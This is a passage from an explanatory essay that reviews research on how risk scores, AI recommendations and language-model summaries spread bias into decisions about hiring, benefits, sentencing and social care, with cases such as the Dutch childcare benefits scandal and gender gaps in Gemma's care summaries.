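Recommendations can have a much larger effect when the user has no strong reason to prefer anyone. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 online participants four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, which hid the purpose of the study and revealed which participants weren't paying attention.

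Anyone who rejected the fifth candidate had to choose either two white candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse. The researchers recorded how often participants chose a white majority. The AI recommendations were simulated, and the most biased ones favoured both candidates from one group and neither from the other:

| Candidates the AI recommended | White majority, high-status jobs | White majority, low-status jobs |
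|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Only the white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The high-status jobs included nurse practitioner and construction manager, and the low-status jobs included housekeeper and food preparer. Without AI, or with balanced advice, participants showed no significant preference by race. With biased advice, they mostly favoured whichever group the AI favoured.

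Less extreme recommendations also affected participants' choices. The researchers based these recommendations on how often real language models preferred white candidates in a simulated screening task. For high-status jobs, participants chose a white majority 75% of the time when the recommendations leaned towards white candidates and 25% when they leaned the other way.

The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. When the advice favoured only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI. Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. Their choices appeared to shift by about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

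The design makes following the AI unusually easy. Participants had four suitable candidates for three places, so they had to leave out a good one, and the recommendation gave them a way to choose which. The experiment doesn't show that 90% of recruiters would follow a recommendation to reject the best applicant. Still, real recruiters often have several good applicants and little time, and biased recommendations in such cases could exclude many people from one group.

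Wilson and colleagues didn't test flags or trait scores, so their results can't show that a description would have been safer. A score could also break a tie. If the report gave the white candidates 82 for conscientiousness and the others 74, a hurried recruiter might choose the white candidates even without a recommendation.

### Whose bias is larger

In both experiments, participants showed no significant bias on their own. Biased recommendations could therefore introduce discrimination, but there was little for fair ones to correct. Real employers may already be biased. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

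Suppose a recruiter, deciding alone, would invite 50% of qualified men and 30% of equally qualified women to interview, while the software recommends inviting 40% of each. If the recruiter follows the software in half the cases, chosen at random, and decides the rest alone, the recruiter will invite 45% of the men and 35% of the women. Removing the recommendation would widen the gap from 10 percentage points to 20.

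The result reverses if the recruiter is fair and the software is biased. The recruiter would invite 40% of each group, and the software recommends 50% of the men and 30% of the women. If the recruiter follows the software half the time, the gap is again 10 points, but now removing the recommendation eliminates it.

More generally, if u is the gap the user would create alone, r is the gap in the recommendations, and w is the share of cases in which the user follows them, the resulting gap is

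(1 - w)u + wr

Removing the recommendation sets w to 0 and leaves u. That reduces discrimination when the recommendations are biased in the same direction as the user but more strongly, and increases it when the user is more biased than the recommendations. The formula assumes that the user follows the advice equally often for each group, which was not true across Kentucky as a whole. A description that replaces the recommendation can also influence the user, as the unbiased flags influenced clinicians, so u has to be measured while the user can see that description.

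Until the hospital has measured these gaps among its recruiters, it can't know whether removing the recommendation would protect applicants from the software's bias or expose them to the recruiters' own bias.

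## What do courts, agencies and recruiters do with scores?

Courts, agencies and recruiters set thresholds, follow scores for some people but not others, and read scores as verdicts on people's suitability. Each of these practices can lead to discrimination even when the score itself contains no verdict. Researchers have also looked for a subtler misuse, in which prejudiced users exploit an accurate score to discriminate more precisely, but the evidence for it is weaker.

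### A threshold that depended on staffing

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, scored applications for rent and childcare benefits. The junior finance minister explained the system in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Each month, a model gave every new or changed application a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained errors. The model was trained on thousands of earlier applications that staff had found to be correct or incorrect. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Case workers checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.

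The score didn't indicate whether a family deserved the benefit or what the agency should do. The case workers never saw it and didn't know why an application had reached them, so the score itself could not have influenced them.

The agency selected as many applications as its staff could handle, with no fixed score threshold. A family might therefore avoid a check one month and face one the next only because more case workers were available. When few were available, only the highest scores led to a check. As in the hiring examples, selecting so few tends to increase the ratio between groups' selection rates.

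Being selected could hurt people before a case worker had decided anything. The agency held back payment on new applications, sometimes for several months, and the letter acknowledges that this could cause financial difficulties. People who already received a benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that the agency suspended the benefits of those it selected, which fits new applicants better than people who already received a benefit.

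One of the model's several dozen features was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants with two citizenships counted as Dutch if either was Dutch. Not having Dutch citizenship raised the score, but was never enough by itself to trigger a check. The agency included this feature partly because a criminal gang had recently used Bulgarian citizens to claim benefits, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch citizenship.

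In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality can matter for childcare benefits because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully to receive them. But the authority's report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found that the model had no feature for lawful residence. It treated foreign nationality itself as a sign of error. The authority later fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

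Amnesty International called the practice racial profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship didn't make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since two applicants who differed only in whether they were Dutch could get different scores.

The agency removed the citizenship feature from the childcare model in October 2018, after the feature had stopped improving predictions, and from the rent model after April 2019. But the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) told parliament in a letter that another feature, the age of the applicant's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality. The agency used it to tell how long someone had been in the Netherlands. According to the letter, single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 people whose applications case workers had checked.

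Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, reports that the odds of selection by the model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018. If the agency selected 1% of other recipients, for example, the 2018 ratio would mean that it selected about 5.5% of those of foreign descent. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, so the citizenship feature may explain only part of this gap.

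### Equal treatment after unequal selection

The agency later investigated what happened to the people it had selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) counts nearly 93,000 selected applications. Case workers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them, but the report doesn't cover whether those decisions were right. According to the 2021 letter, case workers sometimes cut benefits wrongly because documents hadn't arrived or the agency had failed to record them properly. Under the strict rules of the time, a small mistake could also cost a family a great deal.

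The agency then used the results of these checks as new training examples for the model. If case workers were too strict, the model could learn to treat the families they had penalised as examples of error. The agency also trained the model on some randomly selected applications, which would have limited this problem but not necessarily removed it.

The agency compared 1,200 files on people selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks to find out whether case workers had been harsher on those the model selected. It found no sign that they had. For instance, when parents applying for childcare benefits didn't fully answer a request for documents, case workers sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases selected by the model and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. They should have sent one every time before stopping a benefit.

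This comparison can't show that the model didn't discriminate. The childcare comparison group was people with large benefits, whom the agency also considered high-risk, and Equinet reports an odds ratio of 3.52 for people of foreign descent in that selection too. The comparison group for rent benefits was unsuitable. Even if case workers treated everyone they checked alike, a group they checked more often would lose benefits more often. With selection rates of 5.5% and 1%, and a 65% chance of losing money after a check, about 3.6% of one group and 0.65% of the other would lose money.

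Of the childcare applicants selected by the model, case workers marked 39% for special handling, compared with 31% of the comparison group. Every later application or change from a marked applicant went to a case worker, so one high score could lead to repeated checks.

The model was part of a larger scandal. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International doesn't attribute all the harm to the model. The rules would have been harsh no matter how the agency selected families, but the score helped determine which families faced them.

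### Following the score for some people and not others

Since 2002, Virginia has calculated a risk score for people who commit certain nonviolent felonies, such as theft, fraud and drug offences. Judges can see the score and decide how much weight to give it. If the score is low enough, the judge receives a recommendation to consider an alternative to jail or prison. The legislature had asked for a tool that could divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison, so the threshold partly reflected that target.

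In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentencing records from before and after judges began receiving risk scores. In response to the scores, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

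One reason was that judges often departed from the score for young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Many people would defend this uneven use of the score. A prediction can't determine how much punishment someone deserves, and Virginia's judges were making that evaluation themselves.

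Stevenson and Doleac found no clear statewide change in racial disparities, although an early version of their paper reported that disparities grew in the courts that seemed to use the score most. Judges also differ in how much they say they rely on the score. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) cites a survey in which about 5% of Virginia's criminal judges said they relied mainly on risk scores, 38% mainly on their own judgement and 54% equally on both. Two similar defendants could therefore get different sentences from different judges, even if neither judge is prejudiced.

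An experiment with American judges produced a more worrying result. For *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked 340 judges to sentence an imaginary defendant. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The table shows the approximate probability that the judge chose incarceration:

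| Defendant | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 46% | 61% |
| Relatively affluent | 60% | 44% |

The same risk information made judges harsher on the poor defendant and more lenient on the affluent one. Perhaps judges who thought about blame saw poverty as a hardship that partly excused the crime, while those who thought about risk saw it as a reason to expect another crime. The experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation, and a short written case lacks much of what a judge learns in court. But the experiment shows that giving every judge the same accurate information won't necessarily make them treat people more equally.

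Users may also follow a score more readily when it confirms a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence, and tested it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants in the Netherlands saw a performance prediction for each of several teachers and imagined deciding whose contract a school should not renew. In a study of 904 people, participants were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was similar whether the score came from an algorithm or a human expert.

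When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They ran this study shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants might also have differed from the earlier participants before the scandal, or been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. Across their experiments, the researchers also found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. So it is uncertain whether officials selectively follow scores in their daily work, and any such tendency doesn't seem to be specific to algorithms.

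### Can a better prediction help someone discriminate?

A prejudiced user might benefit from an accurate and unbiased score. In Khan's model, for example, a loan officer sees a prediction of each applicant's risk of default, adds a penalty to the predicted risk of minority applicants, and refuses anyone above a threshold. The prediction is right on average for both groups but contains random errors.

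Suppose the bank's threshold is 30% and the officer adds 5 percentage points for minority applicants, so they need a predicted risk of 25% or less. An applicant with a true risk of 27% should get the loan. If she belongs to the minority, she will get it only if the prediction happens to be too low. The table shows the chance of refusal when the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and when a better model reduces this to 2:

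| True risk | Standard deviation of errors | Minority applicant refused | White applicant refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10 points | 58% | 38% |
| 27% | 2 points | 84% | 7% |
| 15% | 10 points | 16% | 7% |
| 15% | 2 points | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

For applicants with a true risk of 27%, the better model increases the gap from 20 percentage points to 77, because underestimates of risk no longer get minority applicants past the officer's stricter threshold. But it removes the 9-point gap for applicants with a true risk of 15%, because their predictions are no longer near either threshold. Whether discrimination increases overall depends on how many people fall between the two thresholds.

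Khan assumes that the officer's penalty stays the same when the prediction improves. That is realistic for an officer who dislikes minority applicants or doesn't know that the bank has changed its algorithm. An officer who distrusted them only because the old predictions were unreliable might reduce the penalty. Khan's model implies that auditing the algorithm could miss the cause of an increase in discrimination, because the algorithm could be faultless. In that case, the remedy would be to limit the officer's discretion.

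*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, looked for this effect among 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either to hire one for a simple adding task or to lend one money. The applicants were real people who had already done the task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

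Some professionals decided without AI, while others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which considered gender and nationality, or a "fair" AI, which didn't. These grades rated applicants as better or worse, so the experiment tested evaluative outputs instead of plain scores. Before choosing, the professionals said what kinds of applicants they preferred. If the fair AI helped people discriminate more precisely, those preferences should have influenced their choices more when they saw its grades.

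A preference for men or for Germans had about the same influence with either AI as with none. This is reassuring, but the experiment had a limited chance of detecting Khan's effect, because participants made little use of the AI and so could hardly exploit its accuracy. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They also earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it.

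The AI still had some influence. Professionals deciding alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which suggests that an employer's instructions could matter more than a warning about the AI.

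### Reading a score as a verdict on suitability

Recruiters have long used personality scores to judge how good an applicant is. In a 1995 study, Wendy Dunn, Michael Mount and two colleagues asked experienced managers to judge imaginary applicants with different scores for mental ability and the Big Five traits. The managers relied most on mental ability and conscientiousness when judging whether they would hire someone, and on emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness when judging who was likely to behave badly at work. They drew these conclusions from scores that included no recommendation.

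Trait scores don't necessarily increase discrimination. In a 2008 paper, David Autor and David Scarborough studied an American retail company that replaced informal screening with a computerised personality test in 1,363 stores. They found that minority applicants scored considerably lower on average, but the share of minority workers among new hires did not measurably change. New employees stayed about 10% longer, with similar gains for minority and white workers.

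The test didn't change the balance of hiring between groups, despite their unequal scores. Autor and Scarborough's explanation is that managers' informal judgements had already favoured the groups that scored higher, so the test improved their choices within each group instead. The result is evidence against the fear that testing always makes hiring less equal, but it doesn't show that hiring was fair before or after the test. The study also concerned race, so it doesn't address the ACLU's concerns about autism and depression.

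Recruiters can now get scores from interviews as well as questionnaires. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the recruitment platform of micro1, a company that employs two of the researchers. The company's AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, then rates each relevant skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives an overall score from 0 to 100. These ratings measure ability, not personality, and they are evaluative because a higher rating is meant to be better.

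In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters saw only the résumé and a score for how well it matched the job, while others also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the report then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the rest. The difference of 17.5 percentage points is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 34.

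The recruiters relied on the report. They chose people with slightly weaker résumés, but the share of finalists who had at least a mid-level rating in every skill rose from 23% to 48%. An independent software developer agreed with the AI in 96% of cases about whether an applicant had shown any proficiency in a skill. The recruiters could therefore reasonably treat these scores as evidence of suitability, at least for jobs that needed the skills.

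The second experiment shows how recruiters can turn a score into a rule without being told to. The platform invited 25,536 applicants for a junior programming job to take the AI interview, and about three quarters didn't complete it. The platform didn't reject these applicants, and recruiters could still shortlist them from their résumés. But recruiters ignored them and concentrated on the 287 applicants who had met the platform's passing standard, so not having a score became a reason for rejection.

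That can discriminate even when the scores are fair, because some groups may be less willing or able to take the interview. Women in this experiment were only about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. But Aka and colleagues cite another experiment, with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring applicants to record an interview for an AI to evaluate cut the number who continued by about 53%, and the effect was concentrated among women and the most qualified applicants.

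Evidence on how recruiters use trait scores to discriminate is still indirect. None of these studies gave only some recruiters a trait score and then compared what happened to similar applicants from different groups. Such an experiment could show whether a low extraversion score harms an autistic applicant more than another applicant with the same score, and whether recruiters still use the score when the job, like Marta's, involves working alone.

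### When users corrected a score

People who use scores sometimes make fairer decisions than they would by following the scores alone. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score for the child before deciding whether to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of these decisions for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the investigation rates for calls about Black and white children. The workers reduced it to 9%. In interviews, they said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for what they knew the algorithm missed.

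Most people who use scores may not be very good at correcting them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. To measure skill separately from leniency, it compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

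The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they weren't simply more cautious or more willing to trust it. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

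The better judges and the Allegheny workers both added relevant facts about the person to the score. A recruiter could do the same by asking Marta why she left her last job and learning that the clinic had closed. But if the recruiter adds only a hunch that people like her don't stay, the freedom to override the score becomes another way for prejudice to affect the decision.

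## Do summaries written by language models pass bias on to decisions?

Summaries written by language models can differ by gender or name even when the facts are identical, but the main studies haven't measured how much this changes people's decisions. Many organisations use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to condense files that their staff have no time to read. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County made fairer decisions by considering facts that the risk score missed. If workers learn such facts only from a summary, a fair decision depends on what the summary includes.

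A summary is harder to check than a score. A developer can check whether about 40% of the people who scored 0.4 completed the course, but no similar test exists for a page of text. A summary of Marta's file could be accurate and still leave out that her clinic had closed. Summaries might also cover one applicant's training and another's absences, whereas a score measures the same thing for everyone. The model also determines how strongly each fact is worded. A recruiter who never opens the file can't notice any of this.

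*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of race and gender bias in language models' summaries of people's life stories. Those summaries were for psychological research. In social care and hiring, a summary can affect what care someone receives or whether they get a job.

### Care records with the gender changed

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries of real records from a London local authority. In each record, a social worker described an older person's needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman made a second version of each record that changed only the person's gender, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman excluded records that would not make sense after this change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, which left records for 617 people.

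Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 were leading open models from 2024, and BART and T5 were from 2019.

Rickman compared the men's and women's summaries in three ways. The first used automated tools to rate how positive each sentence was. Rickman dropped one of these tools because it gave the original records different ratings when only the gender changed. The second used word lists to count references to physical health, mental health and physical appearance, as well as subjective terms such as "dirty" and "rude". The third compared how often each word appeared.

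Gemma showed the largest differences:

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Subjective terms | 22,143 | 22,153 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

The men's summaries contained only about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms than the women's. The gap was wider for words that show how serious a problem is. But subjective terms were equally common in both, so a developer who searched the summaries for judgemental language would have missed these differences.

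Individual pairs of summaries show how these differences could affect a reader. Gemma described one man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same record had a woman's name, Gemma wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

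Gemma could have produced such gaps by adding false illnesses to men's summaries, so Rickman searched all the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that were missing from the original records. The four models together added such a term 18 times in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the gaps came mostly from Gemma leaving information out of the women's summaries.

The older models' summaries also included different facts for men and women. One of BART's summaries for a woman ended with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which the corresponding summary for a man left out. The word "unwise" appeared 12 times in BART's summaries for women and 5 times in those for men, which isn't a statistically significant difference. As Rickman points out, a single sentence like this could still influence a decision about the person.

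Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of the measures, and nobody has established why. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary on such research, attributes the contrast with Gemma to one model's training choices. This is plausible, but Rickman didn't examine how either company trained its model. Rickman also used Llama 3 to correct the records and write the gender-swapped versions, so it was summarising text it had produced itself, which may have given it an advantage. Rickman cites one study in which Llama 3 did better than Gemma on similar tests, and another that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material based on Wikipedia. A council therefore can't assume that a model that treats men and women alike in one kind of document will do so in another.

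No social worker used these summaries to make a decision, so the study doesn't show that women would have received less care. Rickman's concern is reasonable because councils allocate care by need and managers may rely on written notes to decide how urgently to act. A later visit should correct some false impressions. According to *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), a statement from Rickman's university, LSE, over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models they use. Gemma and Llama 3 have had several successors since 2024, so the results are a better guide to what councils should test for than to how today's models behave.

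Who is harmed also depends on how the summary is used. A frank account of what someone can't do helps them when they apply for care, but it could count against them when they apply for a job. Gemma's summaries tend to stress men's health problems, so they might disadvantage women when a council assesses care needs and men when an employer is hiring.

### Résumé summaries with facts and evaluation kept apart

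*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) separated the factual part of a summary from the evaluative part and traced both through to a simulated hiring decision. The researchers built 1,073 synthetic résumés from a US government database of job tasks and paired them with real job advertisements. Each résumé had eight versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman.

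Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) produced 982,656 summaries. Each summary had to be exactly four sentences long. The first three could contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience suited the job. The models were told to leave out the name and write "the applicant" or "they", and almost always did so. The models also summarised every version twice, which showed how much the text varied when the name stayed the same. The researchers removed summaries that broke the rules and any incomplete sets of eight, then analysed the remaining 928,568.

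On average, the names made very little difference. They changed the length of a summary by less than one word and its sentiment by at most about 0.01 on a scale from -1 to 1. They also shifted the share of factual sentences about each broad type of work, such as managing or analysing, by less than 2 percentage points.

The evaluative sentence varied more, but mainly in extreme cases. Nghiem and colleagues used software to rate how strongly it presented the applicant as someone who takes initiative. They called a change in this rating large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between two runs with the same name, so 5% of same-name reruns produced a large change. For the most affected pairs of name groups, changing the name raised this share to 9.7% with Gemma, 8.8% with Llama and 7.5% with Qwen, but only 5.3% with GPT-4o-mini.

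A change in wording that a human reader might barely notice could greatly change the software's score. In one summary for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote "the ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name and "staff management" when the applicant had a Black man's name. The software rated the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 for initiative and the second 0.90.

To see whether such changes affected hiring, the researchers had two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, play the hiring manager. No people took part. The models rated each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10 after seeing the résumé with its name, the evaluative sentence alone, or the full summary. These are the results for 5,000 sets of eight versions, using summaries written by Gemma:

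| What the judging model saw | Ratings at least 2 points apart (GPT-4o-mini / Gemma) | Opposite decisions (GPT-4o-mini / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé with name | 5.4% / 8.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 14.0% / 20.6% | 8.8% / 10.2% |
| Full summary | 5.9% / 8.3% | 4.4% / 4.4% |

The middle column gives the share of sets in which the highest and lowest of the eight ratings differed by 2 points or more. The last column gives the chance that two versions of the same résumé get opposite decisions if applicants need a rating of 6 to pass. For example, if six of the eight versions pass, 12 of the 28 possible pairs (43%) get opposite decisions. In most sets all eight versions got the same decision, so the averages are much lower.

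When GPT-4o-mini rated applicants from the résumés themselves, it showed a small but consistent bias, with average ratings ranging from 5.50 for White men to 5.66 for Black and Hispanic women. The gap between the highest and lowest group shrank to 0.04 when it used only the evaluative sentence, and to 0.02 when it used the full summary. The remaining differences did not consistently favour any group. An employer who used the summaries and compared selection rates under the four-fifths rule would probably find no problem, even though an individual applicant's rating could depend on their name.

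Much of the instability would have occurred even if the name had stayed the same. In 72 to 88% of the sets where changing the name caused a large shift in the evaluative sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also caused one. Developers can therefore run a simple check without knowing anybody's race or gender, by generating each summary twice and having a person review the ones that change most.

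### Would removing the evaluative sentence help?

The résumé study is the most direct evidence so far that removing evaluation from a summary would help, because ratings varied most when the judging models saw only the evaluative sentence. But the researchers never tested the three factual sentences on their own. A single sentence also gives a model less information than four, which might make its ratings less stable whatever the sentence says. Ratings based on the full summary, including the evaluation, were about as stable as those based on the résumé.

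A better indication comes from the 10% of cases in which the name most affected how much initiative the evaluative sentence conveyed. In these cases, GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed by at least 2 points 15.2% of the time when it saw the full summary, compared with 7.2% when it saw the résumé. So the evaluative sentence seems to have influenced the ratings even when the facts were next to it. This isn't conclusive, because the factual sentences in those summaries might also have been unusually variable.

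The factual sentences may also have varied more than they appear to. Nghiem and colleagues checked whether each one was true to the résumé and what type of work it covered, but not which individual tasks the model had left out. An omission like that of the woman's chest infection could have passed these checks. In all four models, changing the name altered the vocabulary of the third factual sentence at least as much as that of the evaluative one.

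The résumés given to the judging models included names but the summaries did not, so removing the names may have narrowed the gaps between groups more than summarising did.

A human recruiter might react differently from a language model. People in an earlier experiment mostly followed biased hiring recommendations, but those recommendations named the candidates to pick. It is uncertain whether anyone would treat an applicant differently because a summary said "staff management" instead of "the ability to direct staff".

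### Who is likely to be chosen, and who should be

A user who doesn't want a verdict could ask a model to forecast who is likely to be chosen. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested whether models treat this as a different question from who should be chosen. They wrote 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each describes two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group, usually white men, and one from a disadvantaged group.

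In one scenario, two equally qualified people compete for an interview for a field service technician job. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the employer would pick the privileged candidate and cited documented discrimination as the reason. When the researchers asked it who should get the interview, it picked the other candidate.

To compare models, Bhargava and colleagues counted how often each gave both people the same outcome, or declined to choose between them. Their measure of separation is

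separation = equal outcomes when deciding - equal outcomes when predicting

where both terms are shares of the scenarios, averaged across the six subjects. A model that always predicts unequal treatment but never practises it scores +1. One that answers both questions the same way scores 0. A negative score means that the model treats people equally less often when it decides than when it predicts.

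| Model | Equal when deciding | Equal when predicting | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 24% | +0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 98% | -0.14 |

GPT-5.5 treated people equally slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when deciding, though its negative score might suggest that it discriminates more. The models differed much more in their forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually predicted that one person would do better, and GPT-5.5 almost never did. The benchmark doesn't check forecasts against real outcomes, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5 was overlooking real discrimination or being sensibly cautious.

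The score also depends on the instructions. In hiring and housing, the question about who should be chosen ended with an instruction to select one candidate, which discouraged equal answers. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's separation rose to +0.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to +0.72.

The order of the candidates also affected the models' choices. In the main test, the privileged candidate always came first, and when Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between two job applicants, it picked the privileged one 84% of the time. When Bhargava and colleagues reversed the order, it picked the privileged candidate only about 5% of the time. It mostly preferred whoever came first, with a slight preference for the disadvantaged candidate when both orders are averaged. All six models in the study favoured the first candidate when they had to choose one applicant. If an employer's list happens to put one group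 nearer the top, a model could discriminate against the other group without responding to anybody's race or gender.

### When a forecast becomes advice

An accurate forecast of biased decisions becomes discriminatory when a user follows it. Suppose that employers who compare a white applicant with an equally qualified Black applicant pick the white one 60% of the time. A model that must predict the employer's choice will be right most often if it always names the white applicant. A recruiter who follows that prediction will invite the white applicant every time, instead of 60% of the time. If a developer trains the next model on the recruiter's decisions, that model will predict an even larger gap.

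Giving the recruiter the probability instead of a name would provide more information, but it wouldn't help if the recruiter simply picks the applicant with the higher number. More importantly, the model predicted the wrong outcome. The recruiter needs to know who would do the job well, and the two applicants would do it equally well.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted a difference in 74% of the hiring scenarios, always in favour of the privileged candidate. Nobody acted on these forecasts, so the study doesn't show how often users would mistake them for advice. The mistake would be easy to make, since small changes in a question can affect whether a model gives a prediction or a judgement. In a simpler version of the test, Bhargava and colleagues removed "most likely" from the request for a forecast and asked what each person gets in the real world. GPT-OSS 120B's separation fell from +0.51 to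 +0.06. A recruiter who words a question loosely may not know which kind of answer they got.

### What neutral wording would change

Neutral wording would remove the sentence about how well an applicant suits the job, along with any variation in it linked to the applicant's name. It could also remove words such as "despite" and "complex", which suggest to a care manager how to regard the surrounding facts.

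Neutral wording would not restore the facts that Gemma left out. "Subsequent health complications" is already neutral, but it replaced three diagnoses. Neutral wording could even make this worse if developers confuse neutral with mild. "Requires assistance" sounds gentler than "unable to meet his needs at home", but it gives a care manager less information. If a developer made the men's summaries as vague as the women's, the two would match, but both would understate the need for care.

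Some other biases would also remain after evaluative language is removed. Physical descriptions can suggest a gender without naming it. The prediction that an employer will pick the white applicant contains no evaluation to remove. Rewording the candidates' descriptions also doesn't change which candidate comes first.

To reduce omissions, a developer could require every care summary to include the same kinds of information, such as all diagnoses, falls and hospital stays, and then swap the gender in a sample of records to check that the summaries still include them. Nghiem and colleagues similarly suggest extracting the facts in one step and writing any evaluation in another. Somebody still has to decide which facts to include. If every hiring summary gave the length of each job but left out the reason for leaving, it would treat all applicants alike, but the recruiter still wouldn't learn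 that Marta's clinic had closed.

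## What happens when descriptions are used for purposes their developers did not intend?

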